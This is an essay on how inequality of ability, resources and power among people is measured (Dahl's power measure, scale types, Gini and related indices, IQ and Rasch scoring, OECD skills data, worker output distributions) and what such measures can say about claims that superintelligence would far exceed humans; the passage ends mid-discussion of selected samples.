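# Measuring inequality of capability and power among people, and what it can say about superintelligence

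## Ability, resources and power, and how inequality in them is measured

People differ in what they can do, what they own and how much events depend on their choices. Psychologists measure differences in ability with tests, economists measure income and wealth with tax records and surveys, and political scientists have been trying to measure power since the 1950s. The three fields use very different data but share a few formulas, most of which were first used to study income.

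This older work now bears on two claims about superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The first is that the gap in ability between such a system and the ablest human would be larger than the gap between the ablest and least able humans. The second is that those who control such systems could hold power over everyone else on a scale not seen before. Both claims are that one gap is larger than another, which makes sense only if gaps in ability or power have sizes that can be compared, and it is not obvious that they do.

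### Capability, resources and power

Capability here means what a person, group or machine can do when it tries, as shown by its performance on tasks. Resources are what an actor owns or can draw on, such as money, labour, weapons or computing power. Power is the ability to change what happens, including what other people do. The three differ even in everyday situations, though ordinary speech often treats them as the same thing.

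In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but people would think him mad if he claimed the credit, because the drivers would have kept right anyway. A policeman in the middle of an intersection, however, can make drivers turn when most would have gone straight. To extend Dahl's example, suppose the man on the corner is a rich traffic engineer with a better plan for the intersection than the police have. He has more resources than the policeman and, at least for this task, more capability, but the drivers still follow the policeman's orders.

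The engineer could spend his money on a lawsuit or on helping to elect a friendlier mayor, and then the traffic might change. Dahl distinguishes resources from their use. He calls the resources an actor can exploit the base of power, and he describes the base as inert because it alters nobody's behaviour until the actor uses it. A US president's base includes patronage and the veto. To influence a senator, the president has to promise a judgeship or threaten to use the veto, and Dahl calls such acts the means.

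People can also have more power than their wealth alone would give them. In an undated note, *Measuring Power Inequality (vs e.g. Wealth or Income Inequality)*, Rufus Pollock asks whether anyone has measured inequality of power as such, and gives Mark Zuckerberg as an example. Zuckerberg is rich, but his power also comes from his voting control of Facebook and Facebook's influence over what people read.

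Published indices often combine ability, resources and power. *The Power Gap*, an index for Britain by the British think tank Demos, is described in the RSA's *How much power do you have?* (2010). It has eight indicators: education, occupational status, income, employment, freedom from crime, health, voter turnout and the marginality of the parliamentary seat. Education is close to capability, and income is a resource. The marginality of a seat affects power in the narrow sense, because a vote in a close contest is more likely to change the result. Someone with a high total could have real influence, or could be healthy and well paid but have very little influence.

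### Dahl's measure of power

Dahl's intuitive idea is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B "would not otherwise do". He turns this into a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

Dahl illustrates M with a student named Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If a polite request from Dahl leaves that chance unchanged, M is 0, and Dahl has no power over Jones's reading by that means. If a threat to fail Jones in the course raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98. M reaches 1 when A unfailingly gets B to do what B would never otherwise have done. M can also be negative, as when a son goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay at home and mow the lawn.

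A's action must also come before B's response, and the two must be connected in some way. Otherwise, A could be credited with power that A doesn't have. Dahl describes a company president whose new policies all win instant compliance, until an investigator finds that the head of the sales department had proposed each one to the president first.

Dahl holds that to compare the power of two actors, one must compare the scope of the responses each can evoke, the number of people who respond, and the change in the probability of those responses. For example, he can get each of ten students to turn up for a Friday examination that they would rather skip, while the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thinks one cannot say which of them has more power without first deciding to treat examinations and parking as comparable,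 because no valid method combines scope, numbers and probability into a single scale. Comparing only the number of people influenced does not solve the problem, since influence over 49 undergraduates on federal aid to education is hardly equivalent to influence over 49 senators on the same issue.

Dahl confines the power relation to human actors (individuals, offices, governments), so his definition covers people who control a superintelligence. But on his terms, "ten times more power than any past ruler" has no fixed meaning. A weaker claim does have a fixed meaning. By any reasonable standard, someone would have more power than a past ruler if they could influence everyone the ruler could, on every matter and at least as reliably, and could also influence more people or settle more matters. This comparison shows who has more power, but not how much more.

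It is also a demanding test, because one actor rarely dominates another in this way. Dahl, March and Nasatir ranked 34 US senators by influence, using roll-call votes from 1946 to 1954. They took senators in pairs and compared how often the Senate passed measures a senator voted for with how often it passed measures he voted against. Senator Magnuson ranked near the top on foreign policy but near the bottom on taxes and the economy. Senator Millikin ranked second on taxes but in the lower half on foreign policy.

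Even these ranks may mislead, because the record covers how senators voted and hardly anything they did beforehand. A senator who influenced nobody, but guessed each time which side would win and voted with it, would rank at the top even though the Senate had power over him. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon, and he doubts that researchers will often have the data to solve it.

### "Power over" and "power to"

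Dahl's definition is one of several that treat power as something one actor has over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) groups it with Max Weber's, in which power means being able to carry out one's will despite resistance, and contrasts both with definitions that treat power as a capacity to act. Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the present means to some future good, and Hanna Pitkin noted that the word comes from French and Latin verbs meaning "to be able". A hermit who grows all his own food has power in this second sense, because he can feed himself, but he has no power over anyone else.

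Philosophers disagree on whether "power over" people and "power to" effect outcomes are separate notions or one contains the other. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) describes one conception that reduces all social power to power over others and a rival that treats the power to effect outcomes as the core. Steven Lukes and Amy Allen count power over people as one special capacity, the capacity to impose one's will. Pitkin thought the two meanings too different to merge. Pansardi, whose view is reported in *Conversation analysis and power*, answers that both refer to the same social facts, since in both cases someone changes another person's incentives and obtains a result. The claim that a superintelligence would far exceed people is mostly about what it could do, which is closer to "power to", while the claim about its controllers is about "power over", so evidence for one is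 not automatically evidence for the other.

A separate dispute is whether people who get what they want without doing anything thereby have power. Brian Barry argued that such cases show only good prospects, not power. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, defends the opposing view that some agents have structural power, but grants that this clashes with the strong intuition that agents exercise power only through intentional action. A measure that records only whether people get the outcomes they want cannot show which of them is right.

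According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Iris Marion Young held that power is a relation, not something individuals possess in larger or smaller amounts. This is an objection to any measure of inequality in power, since asking what share of power the top 1% holds assumes that people possess amounts of it. She added that viewing power as concentrated among a few people misses how domination works in modern industrial societies, where power is widely dispersed and people are still tightly constrained. Young seems right about most power of the kind Dahl describes, since his M is defined for a pair of actors and a particular response, and the values for different pairs do not add up to a total. Some forms of power can be divided into shares, though. Charman (2017), in *The Census and the Second Law*, treats each American's weight of representation in the House of Representatives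 as a finite resource and applies to it an index that economists use for incomes.

### Three kinds of scale, and what "1,000 times" requires

Between 1932 and 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated whether anyone can measure human sensation, but never agreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) thought the members were arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed sorting scales by how much one may change the numbers without losing information. Apart from scales whose numbers serve only as labels, such as those on football shirts, he distinguished three kinds of scale.

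| Scale | What has meaning | Changes that do no harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Rank order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Degrees Centigrade, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight, counts of things |

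A day at 20 degrees Centigrade is not twice as hot as a day at 10, because the scale's zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are 68 and 50 degrees. According to Stevens, measures of intelligence have a similar problem or a worse one. Psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and they don't need to define zero intelligence.

The ratio between two test scores depends on the scale the publisher chooses. If a test has an average score of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far values typically lie from their average) of 15, someone who scores 150 has 1.5 times the average. If the publisher changes the average to 500 and the standard deviation to 100, the same answers earn that person 833 points, or 1.67 times the average. If the publisher sets the average to zero, the ratio is undefined.

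Different claims about a machine's capability require different scales. An ordinal scale can place a machine above every human, but the distances on it are arbitrary, so it can't show how far above. Claiming that the machine's lead is wider than the whole human range requires at least an interval scale that remains valid beyond the best human score. Claiming that the machine is "1,000 times more capable" requires a ratio scale.

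Counts and durations can be compared as ratios. If a programmer fixes two faults a day and a machine fixes 2,000, the machine fixes 1,000 times as many. But that ratio describes output on one task. On another task it might be three, or a million, and the counts alone don't determine how to average these ratios into one number for capability.

Dahl's M has a true zero, the point at which A's action makes no difference, so ratios of M are meaningful. But M cannot exceed 1. An autocrat whose order already settles a matter has nearly the maximum possible power over it, and a successor with better machines could only extend that power to more people and subjects.

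Many statisticians dislike Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that its users ignore both the criticisms it met when it first appeared and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself accepted that, strictly, nobody should compute a mean from ordinal data, but he saw no good purpose in outlawing a practice that often leads to fruitful results. *Representational measurement theory*, a handbook chapter on half a century of work since 1950, accepts that the classical models of physical measurement mostly do not suit psychological phenomena, but rejects the inference that these phenomena cannot be soundly measured. These disputes are about which methods a researcher may sensibly use, and settling them would not make a scale's arbitrary zero any less arbitrary.

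### Measuring how unequal a distribution is

The standard indices of inequality use shares of a total or ratios, so they need a scale with a true zero. Test scores don't have one. Adding 100 points to everyone's score lowers inequality on every one of these indices, though nobody's ability has changed. Money and votes do have a true zero, and most of the methods were developed for money.

The Lorenz curve plots, for each fraction of a population counted from the poorest up, the fraction of total income those people hold together. If all incomes are equal, the curve follows the diagonal, and the more unequal they are, the further it falls below. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve divided by the total area under the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person among many has all of it. *Social inequality* (Chatterjee,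 Ghosh and colleagues, 2015) uses tax data and reports income Gini coefficients of 0.54 to 0.60 for the United States and 0.34 to 0.38 for Denmark.

A top share is a simpler measure. It is the fraction of the total held by a stated top group, such as the richest 1%. Percentile ratios compare two groups, for example the income of the top 10% with that of the bottom 10%, or with that of the bottom 40% (the Palma ratio). These ratios can differ between countries with the same Gini. According to *A simple method for measuring inequality* (2020), Greece and Thailand both had a Gini of 0.360 in 2015, but the richest tenth took 13.8 times as much as the poorest tenth in Greece and 8.9 times as much in Thailand. The Gini responds mostly to the middle of the distribution, which the ratio of top to bottom leaves out.

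Economists judge inequality indices by a few axioms. Anonymity requires that the index stay the same when two people swap holdings. Scale invariance requires that it stay the same when everyone's holding grows by the same factor, so that changing currency does not alter measured inequality. The transfer principle requires that it rise when something passes from a poorer holder to a richer one. The Gini satisfies all three. A top share satisfies the transfer principle only loosely, because a transfer from a poor person to a middling one leaves the share of the top 1% unchanged. Ray and Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System* (1973), adopt the transfer principle for an index of how unevenly states hold "power potential", which counts as resources here.

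The axioms can be disputed. In *Inequality metrics and the question of power*, Hickel rejects the focus on relative measures, arguing that the absolute gap is what matters to the poor. If incomes of 1 and 10 double to 2 and 20, the Gini stays the same but the gap widens from 9 to 18. Anonymity is harmless for income but more awkward for power, because an index that satisfies it gives the same score whether a given share of power belongs to an elected government or a usurper.

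Heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve, require another measure, such as the exponent of a power law. Chatterjee and colleagues find that high American incomes follow a power law in which the density of people at income w is proportional to w^−2.52. The number of people with incomes above w is then proportional to w^−1.52, so doubling the threshold divides that number by about 2.9, however high one starts. For the top range of Danish incomes, the density exponent is 4.41, and each doubling divides the number by about 11. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Under a normal curve, each doubling divides the number by a larger factor than the last. Going from two standard deviations above the mean to four divides the number of people above by roughly 700, and going from four to eight divides it by some 50 billion. The exponent describes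 how quickly the number of holders falls towards the top, but it cannot describe one holder who is far beyond all the others.

Both claims about superintelligence concern that last situation. Suppose, for example, that nine people hold 1 unit each and a tenth holds 1,000. The tenth has 1,000/1,009 of the total, or 99.1%. When one person holds a share s and the other members of a group of N hold equal amounts, the Gini is s − 1/N, here 0.991 − 0.1 = 0.891. If the tenth person instead holds 1,000,000 units, the share rises to 99.9991% and the Gini to 0.900.

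| Measure | Tenth person holds 1,000 | Tenth person holds 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to each of the others | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of the tenth person | 99.1% | 99.9991% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Ray and Singer's index | 0.990 | 0.99999 |
| Theil index | 2.23 | 2.30 |
| Mean logarithmic deviation | 3.92 | 10.13 |

The gap has grown a thousandfold, but the Gini has changed by only 0.009 because it was already close to its maximum. For ten people, that maximum is 1 − 1/10, because even a person who owns everything makes up a tenth of the population. Ray and Singer disliked this dependence on group size and devised an index that divides the standard deviation of the shares by its largest possible value. Their index has a maximum of 1 for a group of any size, but it still can't rise much once one holder has 99%.

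The Theil index multiplies each person's income relative to the mean by the logarithm of that relative income, then averages the results. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of people, about 2.30 for ten people, so economists' description of it as unbounded is true only if the population can grow. Suppose one of the ten pulls further ahead, and the combined share of the other nine falls from 0.89% of the total to 0.0009%. The mean logarithmic deviation, which averages the logarithm of the mean divided by each income, does register this change, because it is sensitive to how far the nine have fallen behind the mean. The top share also registers it if one looks at the share left to the nine.

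Ratios are suited to measuring extreme gaps because they have no upper limit. *A simple method for measuring inequality* criticizes them for this, because it makes them hard to interpret and to compare across countries, which is a fair complaint for national incomes. But when gaps are extreme, a bounded index such as the Gini can mislead. If one person among eight billion owned half of everything and the rest shared the other half equally, that person would have about eight billion times as much as anyone else, yet the Gini would be 0.50, lower than the figure for American incomes.

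## Ability tests and physical measurements

A ratio between two people is meaningful only for a trait with a true zero, such as height, weight or the time someone takes to sort a pack of cards. The psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed the intelligence tests that bear his name, used such traits to compare the most and least able people. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (Wechsler, 1935), he concluded that they are closer together than most people believe. The psychologist William Stephenson examined the evidence in a review with the same title (Stephenson, 1936).

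### Wechsler's range ratios

Wechsler drew on some ninety studies, with between 200 and nearly 100,000 people in each. For every trait, he took 1,000 people ranked from lowest to highest and divided the 999th value by the 2nd. He left out the first and last to guard against errors at the extremes. He avoided the standard deviation because he thought very little of his data followed a normal curve. Among 96,239 American soldiers, the 2nd-shortest man in each thousand was 152.6 cm tall and the ratio was 1.28, which puts the 999th at about 195 cm.

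| Trait | Ratio of 999th to 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Carbon dioxide breathed out per minute | 1.54 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

Some years earlier, Wechsler had proposed that no human ratio exceeds 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Ratios for difficult learning tasks exceed that limit, and Stephenson considers the proposal a lapse by an otherwise careful scientist. Stephenson accepts that the ratios are strikingly small but notes that they grow with the complexity of the trait.

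The ratios depend a lot on which traits are chosen. The body keeps its temperature and blood calcium within narrow limits, and a person far outside them dies, so the small ratios for those traits reflect the limits of survival and have little to do with ability. The ratios for abilities in the table range from 2.02 to 3.81, but nearly everyone has these abilities to some degree. If 1,000 adults tried to solve differential equations, the 2nd from the bottom would solve none, and the ratio would have no finite value.

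These ratios also depend on where zero is on the scale. The ratio for body temperature is 1.04 in Centigrade but would be about 1.005 if measured from absolute zero. High jumps are normally measured from the ground, but a jumper's centre of gravity is already about a metre up before the jump. Measuring how far jumpers raise their centre of gravity would give a much larger ratio for the same performances.

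Stephenson's own counterexample was an intelligence test that University College London gave to some 400 applicants a year. He put the 2nd and 999th scores at 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He thought a wider mix of people would push the ratio into the hundreds, since the weakest would get hardly any answers right in the time allowed. He added that a longer test with more questions would widen the gap further. It would increase the difference between the scores, but not necessarily the ratio. If each person keeps working at the same pace, doubling the time doubles both scores and the ratio stays at 8. His main point still holds. Wechsler's small ratios are good evidence for height or pulse, where the unit is fixed, but the ratio for a mental ability depends on which questions the examiner counts as one unit each.

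### How an IQ score is made

When Wechsler's book came out, an IQ was still a quotient. According to *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*, the German psychologist William Stern proposed in 1912 to divide a child's mental age by the child's actual age, and Lewis Terman adopted the idea for the Stanford-Binet scale of 1916. An eight-year-old who does as well as the average ten-year-old has an IQ of 10/8 × 100 = 125, and a four-year-old who does as well as the average twelve-year-old would have an IQ of 300. The quotient doesn't work for adults, because average scores eventually stop rising while age keeps increasing.

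Modern tests use rank instead. The publisher gives the test to a sample of people of similar age, puts their raw scores in order, and matches each raw score to the point on a normal curve with the same share of people below it. Suppose half the sample gets fewer than 30 items right, 84% get fewer than 38, and 97.7% get fewer than 42. On a curve with mean 100 and SD 15, those raw scores become 100, 115 and 130. Going from 100 to 115 therefore takes eight more right answers, while going from 115 to 130 takes only four. The SD also varies between tests. *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, a review that pooled results from several tests, gives an SD of 15 for the Wechsler scales and 16 for the Stanford-Binet, so the same rank can earn 130 on a Wechsler test and 132 on the Stanford-Binet.

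The bell shape and the spread of IQ scores therefore come from the scoring and are not evidence of how ability is distributed. If every gap in ability between people doubled but nobody changed rank, the publisher of the next edition would again set the standard deviation to 15.

Ranking all 8 billion people alive in this way would give the top person a score of about 195 (100 + 15 × 6.33), because one part in 8 billion of the normal curve lies above 6.33 SD. A score of 300 would be 13.3 SD above the mean, a level that roughly one person in 10^40 would reach, so no one in the human population could rank high enough to have an IQ of 300 on a modern test. A machine that was ranked with them and outscored everyone would also get about 195, whether it beat the runner-up by one item or by thousands.

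Most actual tests stop much earlier, at a score of 160, according to *IQ classification*. That is about the 99.997th percentile, and around a quarter of a million living people would rank at least that high. Rolph (2019) also points out in *Scaled scores* that subtest scores on Wechsler's tests average 10 and cannot exceed 19, so someone who answers every hard item correctly gets the same 19 as someone who only just reached it. *IQ classification* also cites a finding that a quarter of people get scores 10 points apart on two different test batteries.

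### Item response theory

A rank depends on who else took the test. Item response theory, a family of statistical models behind most large skills surveys, instead estimates how able each person is and how hard each item is, and places both on one scale. The simplest version is the model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. If a person has ability θ and an item has difficulty b, then

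P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Suppose an item asks for 15% of 80 and has difficulty 1. Anna has ability 2, so her chance of getting it right is 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. Ben has ability 0, and his chance is 27%. Someone with ability 1 would have an even chance. Anna's odds are 2.72 to 1 and Ben's are 0.37 to 1, so hers are 7.39 times his. On a harder item, with difficulty 3, Anna's chance falls to 27% and Ben's to 4.7%, but her odds are still 7.39 times his. Where the model holds, comparing two people gives the same result whichever items they take, apart from chance error.

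A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the computer can find only the differences between these values, and the zero is a convention.

Rasch himself got ratios out of the model by writing ability as e^θ, so that someone with twice the ability has twice the odds of success on every item. Anna is then 7.39 times as able as Ben. But on a very easy item, with difficulty −5, she succeeds 99.9% of the time and he succeeds 99.3% of the time. Few people would guess from "seven times as able" that the two could perform so similarly.

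### Whether ability scales have equal intervals

Psychologists worried about units long before Rasch. Thorndike (1927) and his collaborators wanted to know how a mental trait is distributed when measured in "truly equal units". They spent nearly a third of their effort on a method that relied on groups of people with identical scores in a second, correlated trait, then dropped it for another method.

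The Australian psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychologists have mostly assumed that ability is a quantity, without first testing whether it is, and then fitted models that depend on the assumption. Measuring something in physics means finding its ratio to a unit, which is possible only if the thing is a quantity, with parts that add up. Length qualifies because rods can be laid end to end. Michell says that whether ability qualifies is an empirical question. The French mathematician Jules Tannery had made a similar objection when Gustav Fechner claimed to measure the intensity of sensations.

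Defenders of the Rasch model answer that one can test whether an attribute is a quantity without laying anything end to end. They appeal to conjoint measurement, a theory from the 1960s about outcomes that depend on two factors, here a person's ability and an item's difficulty. If the order of the outcomes meets certain conditions, both factors can be measured on interval scales. One condition is that if Anna's chance of getting item 2 right is at least as high as Ben's on item 1, and Ben's chance on item 3 is at least as high as Carl's on item 2, then Anna's chance on item 3 must be at least as high as Carl's on item 1. Chances that follow the Rasch formula always satisfy this condition.

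But nobody observes these chances. Each person normally answers each item once, and researchers estimate the chances with the model that is in dispute. Michell adds a paradox. On a test without random error, everyone would pass all the items below their ability and fail all those above it, and researchers could learn only an order from the answers. The information about distances comes entirely from the error, and it would be strange if researchers could learn more from a less exact test. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that a model with a quantitative ability makes predictions that data can contradict, so fitting the model does test, to some extent, the assumption that ability is quantitative.

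Even if a model fits the test data well, that doesn't show that equal intervals on its ability scale, θ, are equal amounts of ability. If we replace θ with e^θ and rewrite the formula to match, the model predicts exactly the same answers. But the steps from ability 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, which are equal on the θ scale, become 1.72 and 4.67 on the e^θ scale. Choosing θ means deciding to treat equal changes in the logarithm of the odds as equal changes in ability. This is a sensible convention for comparing groups of people who take the same items, but it could determine what we conclude about a superintelligence. Suppose human abilities run from −3 to 3 on the θ scale and a machine has ability 8. Its lead over the best human is 5, which is less than the human range of 6. On the e^θ scale, its lead is about 148 times the human range.

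### Tests with natural units

Tests that count or time something avoid this dispute. In a digit-span test, an examiner reads out digits at a steady pace and the person repeats them. Most adults manage about seven, or four to five when repeating them backwards. A span of nine is good and a span of five is poor, so the ratio between them is close to 2, as Wechsler would have expected.

But these are the spans of people who have not practised. K. Anders Ericsson and William Chase had a student at Carnegie Mellon University practise for more than 200 hours, and his span rose from 7 digits to 79. He did it by grouping the digits into running times and other meaningful numbers. He had learned a technique for digits and had not improved his memory in general, so his span was back to about six when the experimenters gave him consonants. A range of scores can thus mostly reflect how few people have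 trained, even if it looks like a limit of human memory.

Vocabulary differs by a similar factor. Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated that 20-year-old Americans know 42,000 words on average, and that the lowest 5% know about 27,000 and the highest 5% about 52,000, a ratio of 1.9. Words are only loosely a natural unit, since someone has to decide what counts as a word. If "teach" and "teacher" count as one word, the average drops to 11,100.

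Reaction time is measured in a firmer unit, and training improves it much less. An ordinary adult takes about a quarter of a second to press a button after a light comes on. Athletics officials treat a sprinter who reacts within a tenth of a second of the gun as having moved before hearing it, so the fastest legal reaction is only about two and a half times as fast as an ordinary adult's.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, measured reading speed by timing adults while they judged whether short sentences made sense. In the OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?*, adults at the second-lowest of six literacy levels take about 6 seconds per sentence on average, and those at the top take about 4. Among low-skilled adults in Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, the slowest quarter need more than 10 seconds.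 But a shorter time does not always mean more ability, because the very weakest readers answer faster than people who read slightly better. The OECD suggests that some of them are not trying and others quickly realise that they cannot do the task.

### The OECD survey of adult skills

The sentence test was part of a survey of people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The survey is among the best evidence on how ability varies within and between nations. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports the results on scales from 0 to 500. Adaptive problem solving means solving problems whose conditions change during the task.

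| Skill | Average | SD | Gap between 10th and 90th percentiles | Highest national average | Lowest national average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 260 | 55 | 140 | 296 (Finland) | 218 (Chile) |
| Numeracy | 263 | 58 | 144 | 294 (Finland) | 214 (Chile) |
| Adaptive problem solving | 251 | 47 | 119 | 276 (Finland, Japan) | 218 (Chile) |

In a typical country, the gap in literacy scores between the 10th and 90th percentiles is 140 points, nearly twice the 78-point gap between the Finnish and Chilean averages. Most of the inequality in skills is therefore between people in the same country. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles exceeds 160 points in Singapore and the United States and is below 115 in Lithuania and the Slovak Republic. The OECD finds no clear link between the size of this gap and a country's average score.

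Adults with more schooling score much higher in literacy. Those with a tertiary education average about 283 points, and those who did not finish upper secondary school average about 207, according to the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information processing skills among adults*. But qualifications are only a rough guide to skill when comparing countries. Finns who stopped at upper secondary school average 288, which is higher than the average for tertiary-educated adults in 19 of the 31 countries and economies.

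The survey puts tasks and people on the same scale, so a score gives some indication of what a person can do. Adults at Level 1 in literacy (176 to 225 points) can find clearly signposted information on a single page, while those at Level 4 (326 to 375) can work through long, dense texts and draw inferences from them. This difference is easy to understand even without knowing whether each point represents the same increase in literacy.

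Researchers can also use common tasks to track changes in the spread, which they cannot do with IQ scores. The OECD (2024) reports that since the previous round of the survey, literacy has fallen among the lowest-scoring tenth of adults in most countries and risen among the highest-scoring tenth.

The survey has no direct information on what the most skilled readers can do, because tasks hard enough to show it would have taken too long to administer. These readers are the 1.1% of adults who reach Level 5 in literacy, which begins at 376 points, about 2.1 SD above the average. Within this group, the survey can hardly distinguish a competent lawyer from the best scholar in the country.

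### Present ability and future achievement

Wechsler called his subject human "capacities", which he took to mean the same as abilities. The psychologist Turkheimer, in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, thinks this was a mistake with lasting effects. A car trunk's capacity is how much luggage it can hold, whereas an IQ score is like the number of suitcases in it now. IQ scores rank people by what they can do on the day of the test, and skills surveys also show how widely people are spread on the tasks included. Neither measures how much more a person could achieve with years of training or a better method. Turkheimer says he is still looking for a good example of a tester who could establish that someone performing poorly had the potential to do much better.

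In Stephenson's account of the book, Wechsler thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference produces a vast difference in what the two accomplish. Stephenson expected mental abilities to differ more than Wechsler's ratios suggest, but he agreed that human capacities range less widely than people imagine. Unlike Wechsler, he concluded from this that with sound training most people of good intelligence could reach high levels in mathematics, medicine or politics. They disagree about what people with a given level of ability go on to achieve, so settling the question would require counting what people produce, which test scores don't measure.

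## Records of work output

Employers, journals and sports leagues keep many counts of what people produce. Researchers can use these counts to test Wechsler's belief that small differences in ability lead to vast differences in accomplishment. Ratios between the counts are meaningful, but the counts also depend on how long people have worked, which tasks they got and whether they had the chance to appear in the records.

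### Output in ordinary jobs

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) reports the standard deviation of workers' output as a percentage of the average worker's output. It was about 19% in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs, where complexity means how much information the worker has to process. It was considerably larger in sales jobs.

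They made two corrections that earlier studies had left out. The first is for measurement error, which makes workers look more different than they are. A packer's count for one week depends partly on luck, such as whether a machine jams. Suppose the weekly counts have an SD of 25% of the mean, and lasting differences between packers account for 64% of the variance (the square of the SD). The SD of the packers' usual output is then 25% × √0.64 = 20%.

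The second correction is for range restriction. Employers turn away or dismiss many of the weakest workers, so the people on the payroll differ less in output than the people who might apply. If an employer could foresee everyone's output and hired only the better half of the applicants, an SD of 20 units among applicants would shrink to about 12 among those hired. Real employers choose much less accurately, so the SD shrinks less. The corrected figures describe possible applicants better than they describe colleagues in the same office.

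An SD can be converted into a ratio between a strong worker's output and a weak one's. In a highly complex job, someone one SD above the mean produces 148% of the average output and someone one SD below produces 52%, a ratio of 2.8. The table assumes that output follows a normal curve.

| Job complexity | SD as a share of the mean | Ratio of 84th to 16th percentile | Ratio of 99th to 1st percentile |
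|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 32% | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| High | 48% | 2.8 | None |

The last ratio doesn't exist because the normal curve gives the worker at the 1st percentile an output of −12% of the average. Most counts of output can't go below zero, even though some workers do more harm than good. So the normal curve can't be exactly right for complex jobs, and output in those jobs probably has a longer tail on the right than on the left. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a normal curve, avoids negative values. With an SD of 48% of the mean, it gives a ratio of about 8 between the 99th and 1st percentiles.

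### The case for heavy tails

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued that the skew is far greater than this. From 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, they concluded that individual performance follows a power law. They left out workers rated only by a supervisor, because employers often tell supervisors to make their ratings fit a bell curve. Some specialists had also advised dropping an employee with unusually high sales from the data before analysing it.

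The largest of their five studies covered 490,185 researchers who had published in a top-five journal in any of 54 academic fields between January 2000 and June 2009. In agriculture, the 25,006 authors averaged 1.91 articles each, with a standard deviation (SD) of 2.54. If the counts followed a normal curve, about 35 authors would have ten or more articles (more than three SDs above the mean), but 460 did. Grammy nominees and members of the US House of Representatives show a similar excess.

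| Group | People | Threshold | Expected number under a normal curve | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture researchers | 25,006 | 10 or more articles | 35 | 460 |
| Grammy nominees | 3,313 | More than 10 nominations | 5 | 64 |
| US Representatives | 8,976 | More than 13 terms | 13 | 173 |

O'Boyle and Aguinis fitted a normal curve and a power law to each sample and measured the misfit of each with the chi-square statistic. This is the squared difference between the actual and expected number of people in each category, divided by the expected number and summed over all categories. The power law fit better in all 54 academic fields, all 42 groups of entertainers and 31 of the 42 groups of politicians. Across the academic fields, the average misfit was about 24,000 for the power law and 44 trillion for the normal curve.

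The misfits in the trillions are less impressive than they look. If a normal curve predicts a millionth of a person with 20 articles and one such person exists, that person alone adds about a million to the statistic. The normal curve was also implausible for these data from the start. With the mean and standard deviation of the agriculture researchers, it predicts that 23% of them published fewer than zero articles, though everyone in the sample had published at least one. A misfit of 24,000 is also very poor, since a curve that matched the data would normally have a misfit close to the number of categories.

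Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, argue that the power-law conclusion doesn't follow, and add the lognormal distribution to the comparison. They seem right, because the counts show only that the normal curve is wrong for these groups. Many skewed distributions would fit them better than a normal curve, and some have much thinner tails than a power law.

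### Selected samples and uneven opportunity

Another objection is that the samples consist of elite researchers, athletes and entertainers, who come from the upper tail of the performance distribution. In a 2014 reply, which Marritt recounts in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, James Beck, Alexander Beatty and Paul Sackett showed that the upper tail of a normal distribution looks highly skewed when sampled alone.

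Suppose research ability follows a normal curve and only people more than two standard deviations (SD) above the mean, about one in 44, ever publish in a top journal. Half of these people would be within 0.28 SD of the threshold, while the top 1% would be more than 1.5 SD above it. A graph of their ability would show a crowd on the left and a long tail on the right, even though ability in the whole population follows a normal curve.

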